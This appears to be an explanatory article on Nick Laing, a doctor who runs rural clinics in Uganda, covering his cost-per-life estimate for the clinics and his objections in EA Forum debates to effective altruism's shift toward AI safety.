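# Nick Laing on AI safety and global health in effective altruism

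## Who is Nick Laing, and how did he estimate the value of remote health centres?

Nick Laing is a New Zealand doctor who runs OneDay Health, a network of small clinics in Ugandan villages far from any government health facility. He often writes on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, where he argues for global health work and questions how far the movement should turn toward artificial intelligence. He does not deny that AI could be dangerous, but he mostly disagrees about where money and attention should go and what evidence should be enough to redirect them.

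Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Much of its early work was in global health and development, which aims to reduce disease and poverty in low-income countries. In this field, EA typically uses cost-effectiveness estimates, which calculate how much good, such as deaths averted, a given sum buys. The rest of the movement treats estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell as a benchmark. GiveWell compares programmes with giving cash to very poor households. Its *Clinton Health Access Initiative*, a review of a diarrhoea programme in Nigeria, applied a threshold of ten times the value of cash.

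Another part of the movement works on AI safety, the research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Many of its supporters worry about existential risk, the chance that humanity will go extinct or have its prospects permanently ruined. Some are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Laing calls himself mostly a neartermist, someone who gives priority to people or animals alive now or soon. The two camps share a forum, many recruits and some funders, including the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so a shift toward one affects the other. Laing's dispute with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours was about such a shift.

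### The doctor and the clinics

Laing comes from Christchurch, according to RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster. He has a medical degree from the University of Otago, a diploma in tropical medicine from London and a master's in public health from Cambridge. He also has over ten years' experience managing rural health centres in northern Uganda, according to OneDay Health's *Management Team*. The Mulago Foundation, one of his funders, says in its profile *Nick Laing* that his Cambridge thesis was about the costs of different health models in Uganda. On the forum, where he posts as NickLaing, he thanks Cambridge's EA students for helping him see in 2018 that he could do more good by concentrating on remote places.

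Laing founded OneDay Health with Emmanuel Ochola, a Ugandan nurse, and Pranav Sridhar, a social entrepreneur from India. The Queen's Commonwealth Trust, an early funder, counted four centres in early 2018 and later 29, including ten that opened in March 2021 with its money. Another funder, DRK Foundation, reports the latest figures in *OneDay Health*, with 74 centres, 24 of them launched in 2025, and 417,000 patients treated since the start.

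The organisation looks for what it calls healthcare "black holes", rural areas more than five kilometres from a government facility. According to Laing, about five million Ugandans live in one. OneDay Health's *Our Five Step Launch Process* describes how a centre opens. Staff pick out candidate areas on a map showing government facilities and population and census data, then visit to see whether a village wants a clinic and could sustain it. They rent a two-room building and bring the nurse, furniture and medicines in one pickup truck, and the nurse starts seeing patients that day. The clinic stocks about 50 medicines for 30 common conditions, and the nurse follows written guidelines for diagnosis and treatment. A manager checks the work weekly for the first month and monthly after that.

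None of this would have been easy a decade earlier. OneDay Health's *The Challenge* lists what changed: cheap solar power, phone coverage, passable dirt roads, iron-roofed buildings for rent, and thousands of newly qualified nurses who could not find jobs. Donors pay to launch each centre, now estimated to cost $4,000, and patients' fees are supposed to cover most of the running costs.

### The estimate

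Laing included a first version of his calculation in his master's dissertation in 2019. He later published it on the forum as *Remote Health Centers in Uganda - a cost effective intervention?*, using patient numbers collected throughout 2022. OneDay Health then had 38 centres. A randomised trial would have cost five to ten times its annual budget, so Laing built a model instead.

The unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY: one year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to illness weighted by its severity. For each disease he took the average number of DALYs that a case costs in Uganda, from the Global Burden of Disease dataset, and scaled it down for mistakes:

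DALYs averted per patient = average loss per case × chance the diagnosis is right × chance the treatment works

For a child under five with malaria, this comes to 0.179, or about two months of healthy life. The health charity PSI had used a similar method. For contraceptive injections, he borrowed a figure from another charity, Lafiya Nigeria, and cut it by what he called an arbitrary 30%. Multiplying these figures by the number of patients an average centre sees in a month gives the following results.

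| Treatment | Patients under 5 × DALYs each | Patients over 5 × DALYs each | DALYs averted per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 28.2 × 0.179 | 40.1 × 0.131 | 10.30 |
| Pneumonia | 7 × 0.375 | 2 × 0.036 | 2.70 |
| Diarrhoea | 7 × 0.021 | none counted | 0.15 |
| Sexually transmitted infections | n/a | 7.3 × 0.00038 | 0.00 |
| Contraceptive injections | n/a | 3.8 × 0.146 | 0.55 |
| Total | | | 13.70 |

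Malaria accounts for three quarters of the estimated benefit. About 40% of patients come with other conditions, such as skin infections or high blood pressure, and the model includes no benefit from treating them.

A centre cost about $350 a month to run, of which patients paid 75% and donors the remaining $87.50. Launching a centre cost $3,000 at the time, which Laing spread over five years at $50 a month. Donors therefore spent $137.50 a month. Dividing that by 13.70 gives about $10 per DALY, or roughly $820 per life saved, counting a life as 82 DALYs.

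This version leaves out what patients pay, on the argument that a visit cost them $1.50 on average while the round trip to the nearest government facility cost $3. Laing also gave a more cautious version. He added the patients' fees back in, subtracted the 40% that went on conditions outside the model, and arrived at $295 a month, or $1,766 per life. (His summary has $850 where the body has $820, and he credits each centre with 2.25 lives a year where his own inputs give 2.0. Neither slip matters much.)

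His headline was that the centres looked "more cost-effective than top GiveWell interventions", with huge uncertainty. He later used $5,500 per life as the bar for GiveWell's top charities, almost seven times his lower figure for the centres and about three times his higher one. But GiveWell marks its charities down for things like the chance that another funder would have stepped in, and Laing's model has no such adjustment. He thought GiveWell was, if anything, too hard on the Against Malaria Foundation in this respect.

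### Would the patients have found care anyway?

The formula also has no term for what would have happened to the patient without the clinic. Laing used the burden figure as a substitute. It averages over every Ugandan with the disease, whether they got good treatment, late treatment or none, so it is lower than the harm of an untreated case. Because his patients had worse access to care than the average Ugandan, he reasoned that treating them should prevent at least the average loss. He called this probably the weakest link in the model.

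The first commenter argued that the formula should include the chance that the patient would otherwise have gone untreated, and that Laing had left this factor out while using too low a figure for the badness of malaria. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel out. Laing accepted this description and agreed that starting from untreated malaria would be cleaner, but said a figure was hard to find because no one can ethically study untreated malaria today. He also objected to treating care as all or nothing. Most Ugandans with malaria do eventually get treated, but the parasite multiplies exponentially and a delay of hours can matter, so a nearby clinic may save someone who would have reached a distant one too late.

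How much hangs on this shows up when the sum is redone with one input changed at a time.

| Change to Laing's inputs | Donor money per life | With patients' costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $823 | $1,766 |
| Launch costs $4,000 | $923 | $1,865 |
| Centres last 2.5 years, not 5 | $1,122 | $2,065 |
| Patients cover half of running costs, not 75% | $1,347 | $1,975 |
| Half the health benefit is real | $1,646 | $3,531 |
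| A quarter of the health benefit is real | $3,292 | $7,063 |

The centres would still look good if the financial assumptions were all somewhat wrong. The share of the modelled benefit that the clinics really add matters more, because it multiplies everything else and has the widest plausible range. Counting only donor money, the estimate stays under $5,500 if the clinics add at least 15% of the modelled benefit. Including patients' costs raises that threshold to about 32%, which is probably too high, since people who would have gone elsewhere would have paid for that too. The 25% row comes from a commenter who offered it as an "awfully conservative" case and would also have credited the centres with the money patients save on travel.

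Laing estimated the uncertainty in his result by running 1,000 simulations on an earlier version of the model, varying inputs such as costs, disease burden and diagnostic accuracy. Most results fell between half and double the central estimate. He thought this range "massively underestimates the uncertainty", and admitted he could no longer remember how he had done the simulations. The inputs he lists do not include the counterfactual. He also warned that early estimates usually fall with further study, that his burden data were five years old and malaria had probably declined since, and that he was evaluating his own organisation's work.

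### Other ways to reach the same patients

Some commenters asked why donors shouldn't pay for transport to existing clinics instead of funding new ones. Laing answered that nobody could tell over the phone who was ill, that many of these villages have poor phone coverage, and that motorbikes for hire are scarce. Another commenter added that subsidised travel would send more patients to government clinics that are already short of medicine, whereas a OneDay Health centre relieves them of some of their patients. The model does not include that benefit.

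Charities may lead the government to provide less health care itself. Laing conceded that almost any charity's estimate should be discounted for this. He thought the discount should be small in his region, because the government had chosen to upgrade existing facilities and had opened at most one new health centre in northern Uganda in ten years.

A commenter named Joel suggested community health workers, part-timers with basic training who treat people in their own villages, and asked whether nurses might rotate through places too small for a clinic. Laing replied that a community health worker may cover 500 households but typically visits only 5 to 20 a day, too few to catch malaria or pneumonia in the first 24 hours, so in practice sick people go to the worker. He added that these workers usually treat only children under five, and only for three diseases. He put their cost at $4 to $10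 per patient, compared with $1 to $2 at his centres, though he said the organisations involved did not seem to publish the figure.

Cost per patient is a weak basis for that comparison, though, because community health workers, unlike his clinics, have been tested in trials that counted deaths. A trial in 214 Ugandan villages between 2011 and 2014 found 27% fewer deaths among children under five, at about $68 per year of life saved. Laing used a model to estimate that his centres cost $10 to $22 per DALY averted. They may really be that much cheaper, but a modelled figure three to seven times better than a measured one for a neighbouring programme warrants some suspicion. The measured effect has also varied. When Awor, Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues (2025) followed a larger version run by two organisations, only the one that overhauled its programme midway achieved a significant fall in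 child deaths.

Annette Nakakande, a Ugandan commenter, asked why OneDay Health was thinking about other countries when so much of Uganda was still without care. Part of Laing's answer was that fee-paying clinics like OneDay Health's would not survive in the worst-served area, the north-east, because it is too poor and thinly populated.

### What has tested the estimate since

No trial has yet measured whether the centres save lives at the price Laing calculated. Two bear on parts of the question.

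*Distance, price and healthcare use in rural areas* (Lagarde, 2025) is a registered randomised trial with a Ugandan organisation. Lagarde does not name the organisation, but its clinics match OneDay Health's description. The trial pairs 40 remote villages and opens a clinic in one village of each pair first. The main outcome is how often children under five with serious symptoms go without formal care, and the researchers also test households for malaria at the end. These measures are close to the missing term in Laing's formula, but the trial does not measure deaths. With 800 children, it can reliably detect only a large change, around 19 percentage points if half the children in the comparison villages go without care. It was due to finish in September 2026, and the registry entry contains no results.

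OneDay Health is the named partner in the other trial, which Cohen, Dizon-Ross and colleagues (2026) describe in *Using a Discounted Hour at Clinics to Extend Healthcare Access*. It covers 239 villages around 44 centres. People in about half of the villages are offered cheap visits in the early morning, those in roughly a sixth are offered the same low price at any hour, and the rest form a control group with only a token discount. The trial tests whether the cheap morning visits bring in people whom the normal fee keeps away. The researchers put that fee at $2.51 on average and think it is probably too high for poorer households. The fee affects the $820 figure, which relied on a visit costing patients half as much as the journey it replaced. If transport still costs about $3, a $2.51 fee removes most of that saving.

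Funders have also looked at the organisation, but choosing a grantee is less rigorous than evaluating an effect. The Mulago Foundation wrote that the solution "looks like it works". In *Scalable Architecture*, OneDay Health likewise claims only that new centres "might be" among the most cost-effective ways to save a life.

### Pricing one patient at a time

Laing later made similar calculations for individual patients. Over two months, he and his wife looked for seriously ill people whose treatment they could fund at roughly GiveWell's cost per life saved. They chose three girls and turned down about five other cases. This time he explicitly accounted for what would have happened without their help. He multiplied the chance that nobody else would have paid by the improvement in the odds of survival, reduced the result if he expected lasting disability, and divided the cost of treatment by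 that figure.

Treating a girl with infected burns over about 30% of her body cost $600. Laing estimated a 90% chance that she would otherwise have gone without help, a 15-percentage-point gain in survival from treatment, and a later quality of life at 70% of normal, which comes to $6,349 per life. His figures were $4,000 for a severely malnourished girl and $6,888 for a seven-year-old who needed heart surgery. These estimates are sensitive to his assumptions. Laing later thought he had been too hopeful about the malnourished girl's chances without treatment, and his revised guess would lower her figure to between $2,000 and $2,700.

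The malnourished child recovered. The girl with burns died of infection before her skin graft, and the heart operation was still delayed by a backlog when he wrote. He became less keen on turning the idea into a charity, because suitable patients were hard to find and the cost of searching for them could outweigh the benefit. When a reader suggested that he trust his medical instincts over the spreadsheet, he disagreed, saying that his expectations about what will do the most good often prove wrong when he runs the numbers. He estimated that the $3,100 for the heart operation would save about half a life, while the same money might save a couple of lives through a OneDay Health centre. He was paying for the operation anyway, and admitted he would probably have done so whatever the calculation had shown.

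## What does he object to in effective altruism's turn toward AI?

Laing wrote his longest statement of his objections to the turn toward AI on 20 and 21 March 2025, in response to the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which had just decided to concentrate on AI. The statement is mostly about how a movement attracts people and keeps them together. His objections rely little on cost-effectiveness calculations.

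### What 80,000 Hours changed

The organisation and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, explained the decision in a forum post, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Staff had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but they now thought AGI was plausible by 2030 and that there was little time to influence it before laws and norms settled. They also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, which they wanted to do first. The organisation would therefore do little or no new research on careers in other fields, and acknowledged those fields would be more neglected as a result.

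Two weeks later, Bowerman set out tentative plans for each programme.

| Programme | What stays | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Old articles stay up, and new visitors still start with a general career guide | No new articles on subjects unrelated to AI safety |
| Podcast | About a fifth of episodes cover other subjects | The share about AI rises from about 40% to about 80% |
| One-to-one advice | Advisers still talk to people interested in other top problems, including animal welfare | Applicants who aren't mainly interested in AI face a higher bar |
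| Job board | Global health, climate and animal welfare jobs still appear | There are probably fewer of them, and staff spend less time looking for them |
| Headhunting | It already focused on AI | Nothing |

Laing had asked why the organisation couldn't keep AI safety as its main cause "while still having some diversification at least". These plans gave him some diversification, but the clearest loss was new articles on global health. The organisation reasoned that listing one more global health job takes little away from AI, but writing an article about global health careers uses time that a writer could have spent on AI.

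### The people it might hurt

Laing began his first comment by saying he was "a little sad and confused". He thought 80,000 Hours had written a warm, upbeat post with almost no recognition that the decision would hurt and alienate people. He suggested 80,000 Hours could have admitted that some would feel sidelined, encouraged them to carry on with whatever they thought most important, and said that it might well be wrong. He added that many people in global health and animal welfare doubt the value of AI safety work because of its record, its tractability or the forecasts for AGI. He didn't say which of these doubts he shared.

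The criticism was partly fair. 80,000 Hours and Bowerman had called the decision a bet with downsides and said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. They had not discussed how people in other fields would feel about the news, or whether fewer people would now discover effective altruism. One commenter, Manuel Allgaier, found the tone clear and sober. But Bowerman apologised to Laing and wished he had done more to deliver the news gently. Arden Koehler, who runs the organisation's website and had reviewed the draft, said she had concentrated on making it clear and short, and wished it had shown more awareness of the downsides. This was the easiest objection for the staff to concede because a kinder announcement would not have changed the strategy.

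### A narrower way in

Laing also worried that people who care about poverty or animals might never join effective altruism if 80,000 Hours talks mostly about AI. Many people first encounter the movement through 80,000 Hours, and he called the other career advisers "minnows" beside it.

Bowerman replied that the organisation exists to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into effective altruism. Laing answered that, whatever its purpose, it plays an enormous part in bringing people in, so it should have publicly weighed the downside of losing some of them. Chana Messinger, a colleague of Bowerman's who had recently joined the staff, called the loss "definitely a hit" but worth taking. Koehler, another colleague, acknowledged that the audience might shrink, but thought the new message could also reach older people and others motivated by urgency. She argued that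 a smaller audience could still do more good overall, because some careers do so much more good than others.

Other commenters put numbers on the possible loss. zdgroff, who works full-time on AI, cited a survey of the movement in which about 30% of members said they would not have got involved if it hadn't focused on their top cause. Romain Barbe, who had translated 80,000 Hours' career guide into French, warned that a narrow AI brand could reduce the movement's supply of effective do-gooders by 13.5%. His figure seems to treat everyone who arrives through 80,000 Hours as lost, which is too pessimistic when the old guide is still online. If only 30% of those people stayed away, the loss would be about 4%. That is also a rough guess, because the 30% presumably includes people whose top cause is AI, who would have no reason to leave, and may miss people who would never have clicked on a site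 about AI.

Both figures describe people who joined under the old approach, so they don't measure how many new people a more urgent message would attract. There is some evidence that such a message can reach a large audience. On 30 July 2025, Laing used his running thread of short posts, *NickLaing's Quick takes* (2023), to congratulate 80,000 Hours on a video about AI that had reached 2.5 million views. By October he put the number at 7 million. It isn't clear from the view count whether any viewers changed career or joined the movement.

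### Would a broader approach bring more people into AI?

Laing thought that 80,000 Hours might be making a mistake even if it only wanted more people working on AI. He suggested it could do better at this by teaching worldview diversification, which means spreading effort over several causes because reasonable people disagree about morality and the facts. It could let people make up their own minds while still clearly putting AI safety at the top. A newcomer who cares about malaria might learn to compare causes and end up choosing AI.

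Barbe's own story fits this. Barbe found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good through work, and would probably have skipped a site about AI or existential risk. Barbe later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and in 2024 gave more to AI than to any other cause. This is only one case, but another commenter, Håkon Harnes, said people usually enter the movement through global health or animal welfare and only gradually take up longtermist ideas.

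Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours conceded that losing some of its traditional audience might even reduce the organisation's impact on AI. But he said a broad approach could miss other audiences and would fail to convey how urgent the staff thought the problem was. Messinger doubted that AI still needed a gentle introduction, since people now come across it everywhere and some of its dangers have become less speculative. Neither side gave figures on how many people each approach brings into AI work.

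The answer also depends on how soon AGI arrives. Someone who discovers effective altruism through global health may take years to move into AI, which is a serious drawback if AGI arrives by 2030. 80,000 Hours has since moved its estimate back somewhat. Its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026 and now refers to the next decade. The staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they still consider the earlier date plausible. A few extra years make Laing's slower route more useful, but 80,000 Hours has kept its strategy.

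### Where should university groups send their students?

The change created an immediate problem for student organisers. Noah Birnbaum, who helps run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, said the group asks students finishing its introductory programme to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours. He said the organisers were already uneasy about this because of 80,000 Hours' emphasis on AI, and would now probably stop.

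Laing thought these referrals had made sense while the organisation at least seemed open to a range of causes. Now, he wrote, sending a student there felt like "a bit of a bait and switch" because the advice "can only lead one way". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the new arrangement was a substantial improvement. He thought it was much better for the advisers to be honest than to pretend to be open if they had strong views about where their advice should lead.

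A commenter named Jason replied that advisers must first choose how far to serve the client's own goals and how far to recruit for a cause. Most therapists have opinions but try not to steer their clients, and nobody thinks this makes them dishonest. The duty to be open about steering only applies once an adviser has decided to steer. Jason did not think 80,000 Hours had ever been, or should have been, a purely client-centred service, but he saw the announcement as a move further toward recruitment.

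Nanda's reply answers the bait-and-switch objection. If a university group tells students that the advisers favour AI before referring them, the students can decide whether to go. But 80,000 Hours could have been honest without narrowing its work, by telling every visitor that it ranked AI first and continuing to research other careers. The case for narrowing has to rest on the urgency of AI and the shortage of staff.

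Students who want different advice have other options. Commenters recommended Probably Good for general career advice and Animal Advocacy Careers for animal welfare work. Another student organiser, akash, pointed out that groups could keep using the old career guide and articles. Laing hoped this was right, but the announcement had given him a different impression. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted cause-neutral services to exist but said his organisation wasn't the right place for them at the time. He hoped that Probably Good, which had just announced it was restarting its advising, would take on much of the work.

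### Disagreeing with a leading organisation

Laing said he had never before had to disagree with the position of one of the movement's top three or so organisations. A week earlier he would have recommended 80,000 Hours to anyone, while mentioning that it focused a little too much on AI for his taste, but now he expected to point people elsewhere. This bothered him because he wanted a movement with room for all its causes, and he thought the decision risked splintering it.

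Many readers shared his regret. In the most upvoted reply to the announcement, a commenter called Rockwell was excited by the AI work but wanted the organisation to launch it under another name and keep 80,000 Hours for people interested in any cause. Koehler said the staff were still considering a second website, but not a new organisation, because creating one would take a lot of work and time and the shift felt urgent.

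Messinger made a more general defence. She wanted the movement's institutions to act on what they believed and to respond when the evidence changed. She also admitted 80,000 Hours could be wrong, because it might put off part of its audience, misjudge the size of the risk from AI, or damage the community it draws on. Laing thanked her for this and said one of her sentences had captured many of the important issues.

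Jason suggested that people stop treating 80,000 Hours as a voice for the whole movement and see it as a specialist organisation, like Animal Advocacy Careers, whose priorities others no longer needed to share. Jason thought the EA Forum and university groups had a stronger duty to serve every cause, because there is usually only room for one of each, whereas anyone can set up another career service. Jason's suggestion would remove the awkwardness Laing described, but probably not quickly. Rockwell pointed out that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a reputation and a place in search results that a new service would lack.

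Laing had called the decision "some bet to make". When Bowerman replied that all the options involved bets, Laing agreed. On the evening of 21 March he thanked the staff in a post, at least five of them having joined the discussion. He said they had helped him understand the decision and made the organisation seem more caring. Ozzie Gooen suggested that replying to critics was simply a good investment for 80,000 Hours, so gratitude might be the wrong way to think about it. Laing accepted that it was a good investment but said he preferred to put things in more human terms.

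He was also glad to see AI risk reach a wider public. On 23 July 2025 he recommended an episode of the British podcast *The Rest Is Politics*, which spent 23 minutes on the subject. He called it one of the most compelling and straightforward explanations he had heard, and encouraged readers to share it with friends outside the movement.

### MacAskill's plan for the movement

In October 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, proposed a larger change. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) argued that effective altruism should take on the task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. He rejected the views that it had done its job and could fade away, or that it should return to its original causes. The new work would include neglected subjects outside ordinary AI safety, such as the welfare of AI systems, the risk that someone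 uses AI to stage a coup, and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15% of members might work mainly on such subjects for now, rising to 30% or more, and that the transition might take up half of the movement's online debate. Work on global health and animal welfare would continue.

Laing agreed that effective altruism could do more to prepare for AGI, but he objected to MacAskill's description of the movement as intellectually adrift. He replied that new ideas come in waves and practical work carries on between them. He listed recent successes, including the $310 million GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, progress against factory farming, the AI video by 80,000 Hours, and the movement's influence at the AI company Anthropic. He asked for caution about moving people out of fields where they had built skills and connections, because the movement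 could lose hard-won progress.

MacAskill answered that he hadn't meant to assess the whole movement, and that doing a lot of good is different from doing the most good. He expected more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so it would be surprising if the old priorities were still right. He also said that movements tend to get stuck, as environmentalists did when they opposed nuclear power. The commenter zdgroff partly agreed with Laing, suggesting that effective altruism feels boring to longtime members but is still fresh to newcomers. zdgroff would worry if more than 50 or 60% of the discussion were about AI, because that would hide how flexible the movement's principles are.

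In practice the two men's views were fairly close. MacAskill thought the new fields couldn't yet absorb many people, and expected most of those interested to follow other careers for now and perhaps switch later. How much Laing's warning should count depends on how much better the new work is. If someone with twenty working years left spends five of them retraining, the new job needs to do at least a third more good per year to make up for the lost time. MacAskill thinks choosing a slightly wrong focus can mean doing ten times less good. A gap that large would easily justify five years of retraining, if anyone could estimate it reliably.

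## How much should measured results count against uncertain estimates of AI risk?

Laing's years in Uganda have left him wary of claims that nobody has checked, including those made for causes he supports. AI safety does badly by that standard because its main aim is to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Its supporters reply that a problem can be the most important one even if progress on it is very hard to measure.

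### How Laing judges evidence in his own field

In late 2022 Laing criticised the evidence for StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Uganda. He liked the charity and was considering a donation, but he distrusted results based on asking patients how they felt. In his experience, people in northern Uganda give low scores before an aid project and high scores afterwards, whether or not it helped. After one terrible farming course, he asked participants whether it had been as useful as they had written. A couple laughed and explained that good marks might bring more help in future. He had the same complaint about studies of cash transfers, and wanted researchers to measure things like haemoglobin levels, school grades and children's weight.

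He also objected when a charity incubator he admired used the number of people its charities had "reached" as a headline figure. He wrote that anyone with $10,000 could reach a million Ugandans with a message, and that what matters is what the message changes. The same objection applies to an AI safety group that counts its trainees or readers.

In February 2025 Laing disputed a warning, reportedly from the head of UNAIDS, that American aid cuts would cause 6.3 million more AIDS deaths in five years. He opposed the cuts, which were hurting his own nurses and patients, but he thought the number was impossible. He estimated that the United States paid for about 16 million people's treatment. Before modern drugs, about 80% of infected adults survived for five years, so even if all 16 million went untreated, about 3.2 million would die. Jason, the commenter who later took part in the 80,000 Hours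 debate, suspected that news reports had dropped a qualification from the original statement. Laing conceded that it might have been a bad moment to raise the issue, but he still thought the figure was at least double what it should be.

### Do AI organisations get an easier time?

In July 2023, Laing suggested that development organisations face more scrutiny than AI organisations, funders and groups that build the movement. He marked this claim "low certainty", and said he wanted more scrutiny of the others rather than less of development charities. He was responding to criticism of the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on people's wellbeing. The institute had asked forum readers for between $200,000 and $1 million, and its appeal drew more than 60 comments, many of them attacking its statistics. Laing agreed with much of the criticism but thought the institute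 was criticised so heavily because it was unusually open.

A commenter named Kirsten replied that the fair comparison was with other charity evaluators, and that GiveWell and Giving Green also publish their analysis and face tough criticism. Laing said this had "shifted my opinion on this somewhat", though he still thought it a pity that evaluators get so much more scrutiny than charities and foundations. Another commenter, lilly, agreed that global health organisations get closer scrutiny, and thought this was largely because they produce more data. She added that the institute was probably competing for GiveWell's donors rather than those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, so it made sense to hold the institute to GiveWell's standard.

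Jason gave the fullest explanation. He wrote that part of the difference comes from the work itself, because nobody can count the pandemics a biosecurity programme has prevented. He also pointed out that global health had been shorter of money, which encouraged its funders to be stricter, and that criticising a small institute carries little risk. Critics of AI labs had recently published under a pseudonym and relied on data they couldn't disclose.

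Only the first of Jason's reasons is a good excuse for AI safety groups. If critics go easy on an organisation because it is rich or powerful, its work will get too little scrutiny however easy it is to measure, which is close to what Laing suspected. Even a group that can't count the disasters it has prevented can publish what it expects to achieve, how, and what would persuade it that its plan had failed. AI organisations do have critics, as a commenter called zchuang pointed out, but the criticism tends to be about research methods and culture rather than cost-effectiveness.

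In September 2023, Laing asked AI safety workers to write about their jobs and how they stay motivated when clear wins must be rare. He said he found it hard enough to stay motivated some days in global health.

### Have the long shots paid off?

Some funders accept weak evidence on purpose. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, argued in 2016 for "hits-based" giving, in which a funder makes many bets that will probably fail, hoping that a few will do enormous good. On 28 July 2023 Laing asked whether Open Philanthropy had a list of these grants, and whether any made since 2016 had clearly succeeded. He acknowledged that six or seven years might be too soon to tell. The thread shows no replies.

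A short run of failures wouldn't prove much. If each grant has a 5% chance of a big success, a funder who makes 20 grants still has a 36% chance of seeing none. With 100 grants the chance falls to 0.6%, so a list that long with no big successes would be strong evidence that the funder had been too optimistic. This test only works if the funder says in advance which grants are long shots and what success would look like. Otherwise people can too easily remember the successes and forget the rest. AI safety grants are also harder to judge this way, because a grant that prevents a catastrophe may have no visible result.

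### Should anyone listen to AI company leaders?

On 16 February 2024 Laing asked why people treated the heads of AI companies as "thought leaders" on safety. He named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He argued that their job is to make their companies grow, so they couldn't speak strongly against AI development even if they wanted to. People don't rely on tobacco executives to explain the dangers of smoking, or oil executives to explain climate change. He thought the AI executives' statements still mattered in practice, but he would rather learn about safety from people who can speak freely.

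The commenter Nick K. asked who saw Altman or Hassabis as authorities. He thought there might be a case for Amodei, because Anthropic's commitment to safety was at least reasonably plausible. Laing said he would be happy to be wrong, but he felt that the public, and sometimes the forum, did see them that way. Nick K. asked for examples, but the thread contains none.

The tobacco comparison is a good reason to discount reassurance from AI executives, but their warnings are harder to assess. A tobacco executive who called cigarettes deadly would have been more believable for speaking against the company's interests. An AI executive who calls the technology dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful, so the motive is less clear.

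Laing remained wary in March 2026, when Anthropic won admiring coverage for refusing a government contract over limits on military use of its AI. He found the admiration for Amodei "a bit icky" and suspected the refusal would be good for business. If he was right, the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would put safety first when doing so would seriously hurt its business.

### What the comparison turns on

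The sums below are an illustration and not Laing's own. Suppose someone spends $1 billion on a programme that slightly lowers the chance of AI killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people. The expected cost of saving a life is then:

Cost per life = money spent ÷ (8 billion × reduction in the chance of catastrophe)

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
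|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0025 percentage points | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

Against a benchmark of $5,000 per life, close to the figure Laing uses for GiveWell's top charities, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000. The results in the table range from four times better than the benchmark at the top to 25 times worse at the bottom.

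No trial can measure changes this small. To detect a fall in risk from 10% to 9.9975% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need more than two billion Earths in each arm. They have to use judgement to estimate the size of the risk and the share of it that the programme removes. To match the benchmark, the programme must remove one part in 4,000 of the risk if the risk is 10%, or one part in 400 if it is 1%. It is unclear whether a billion dollars could achieve either reduction.

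Laing's estimate for his clinics also depends on an unknown, the share of the health benefit that patients would have got anyway. But plausible values for that share change the estimate by a factor of about four, and a trial could narrow that range. For AI risk, the range is a hundredfold, and better data on past programmes may not narrow it much.

People often argue that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies precaution. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and households insure themselves against much less likely losses. This is a good reason to take AI risk seriously before anyone can prove it, but whether a particular programme is worth funding depends on how much of the risk it removes. The same argument applies to nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, so a funder has to compare what the money would do in each field.

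Safety work might also make things worse. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Karnofsky's warning that most things that touch policy have "a high chance of being negative". He included technical research because its results influence what governments do.

Even a moderate chance of harm can greatly increase the expected cost per life saved. Suppose the $1 billion programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only 0.002 points, so the cost per life rises from $1,250 to $6,250, which is worse than the benchmark. A funder therefore needs to be fairly confident about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

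### Does AI risk come first without longtermism?

These sums count only people alive today. In the comments on the announcement by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman, zdgroff, the commenter who works full-time on AI, questioned whether that is enough to put AI first. He argued that ranking existential risk above other causes seems to require longtermism, and perhaps "fanatical" views, which let tiny chances of enormous benefits outweigh everything else. He thought a movement's central organisations should therefore give some weight to causes that don't depend on such views.

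Robi Rahman disagreed, citing an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander to argue that people don't need a theory about the distant future to care that they and everyone they know might die soon. zdgroff replied that this was a good way to explain the problem to the public, and that work on existential risk might well beat the average use of public money even without longtermism. But he was comparing it with the best work in global health and animal welfare, a much harder test.

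Michael Dickens took a similar position. He thought people could care about existential risk without being longtermists, but would probably need longtermism or something like it to make it their top priority. He wrote that, in the near term, work against factory farming looked much more cost-effective than work on existential risk, and GiveWell's top charities probably did too.

Greg Colbourn doubted the part about GiveWell. He suggested that campaigning for a pause in AI development might cost no more than a few billion dollars for each extra year gained, or around $1 per year of healthy life. That is roughly the cost per person if $8 billion gives another year to 8 billion people who would otherwise all have died. But the campaign might fail, or the world might have survived without a pause. Laing's figures of $5,500 per life and 82 years per life work out to about $67 per year of healthy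 life. Colbourn's campaign would match that if it had about a 1.5% chance of gaining a year that everyone would otherwise have lost. That makes Dickens's "probably" reasonable, but someone who expects disaster soon and thinks a pause is achievable could easily reach Colbourn's conclusion.

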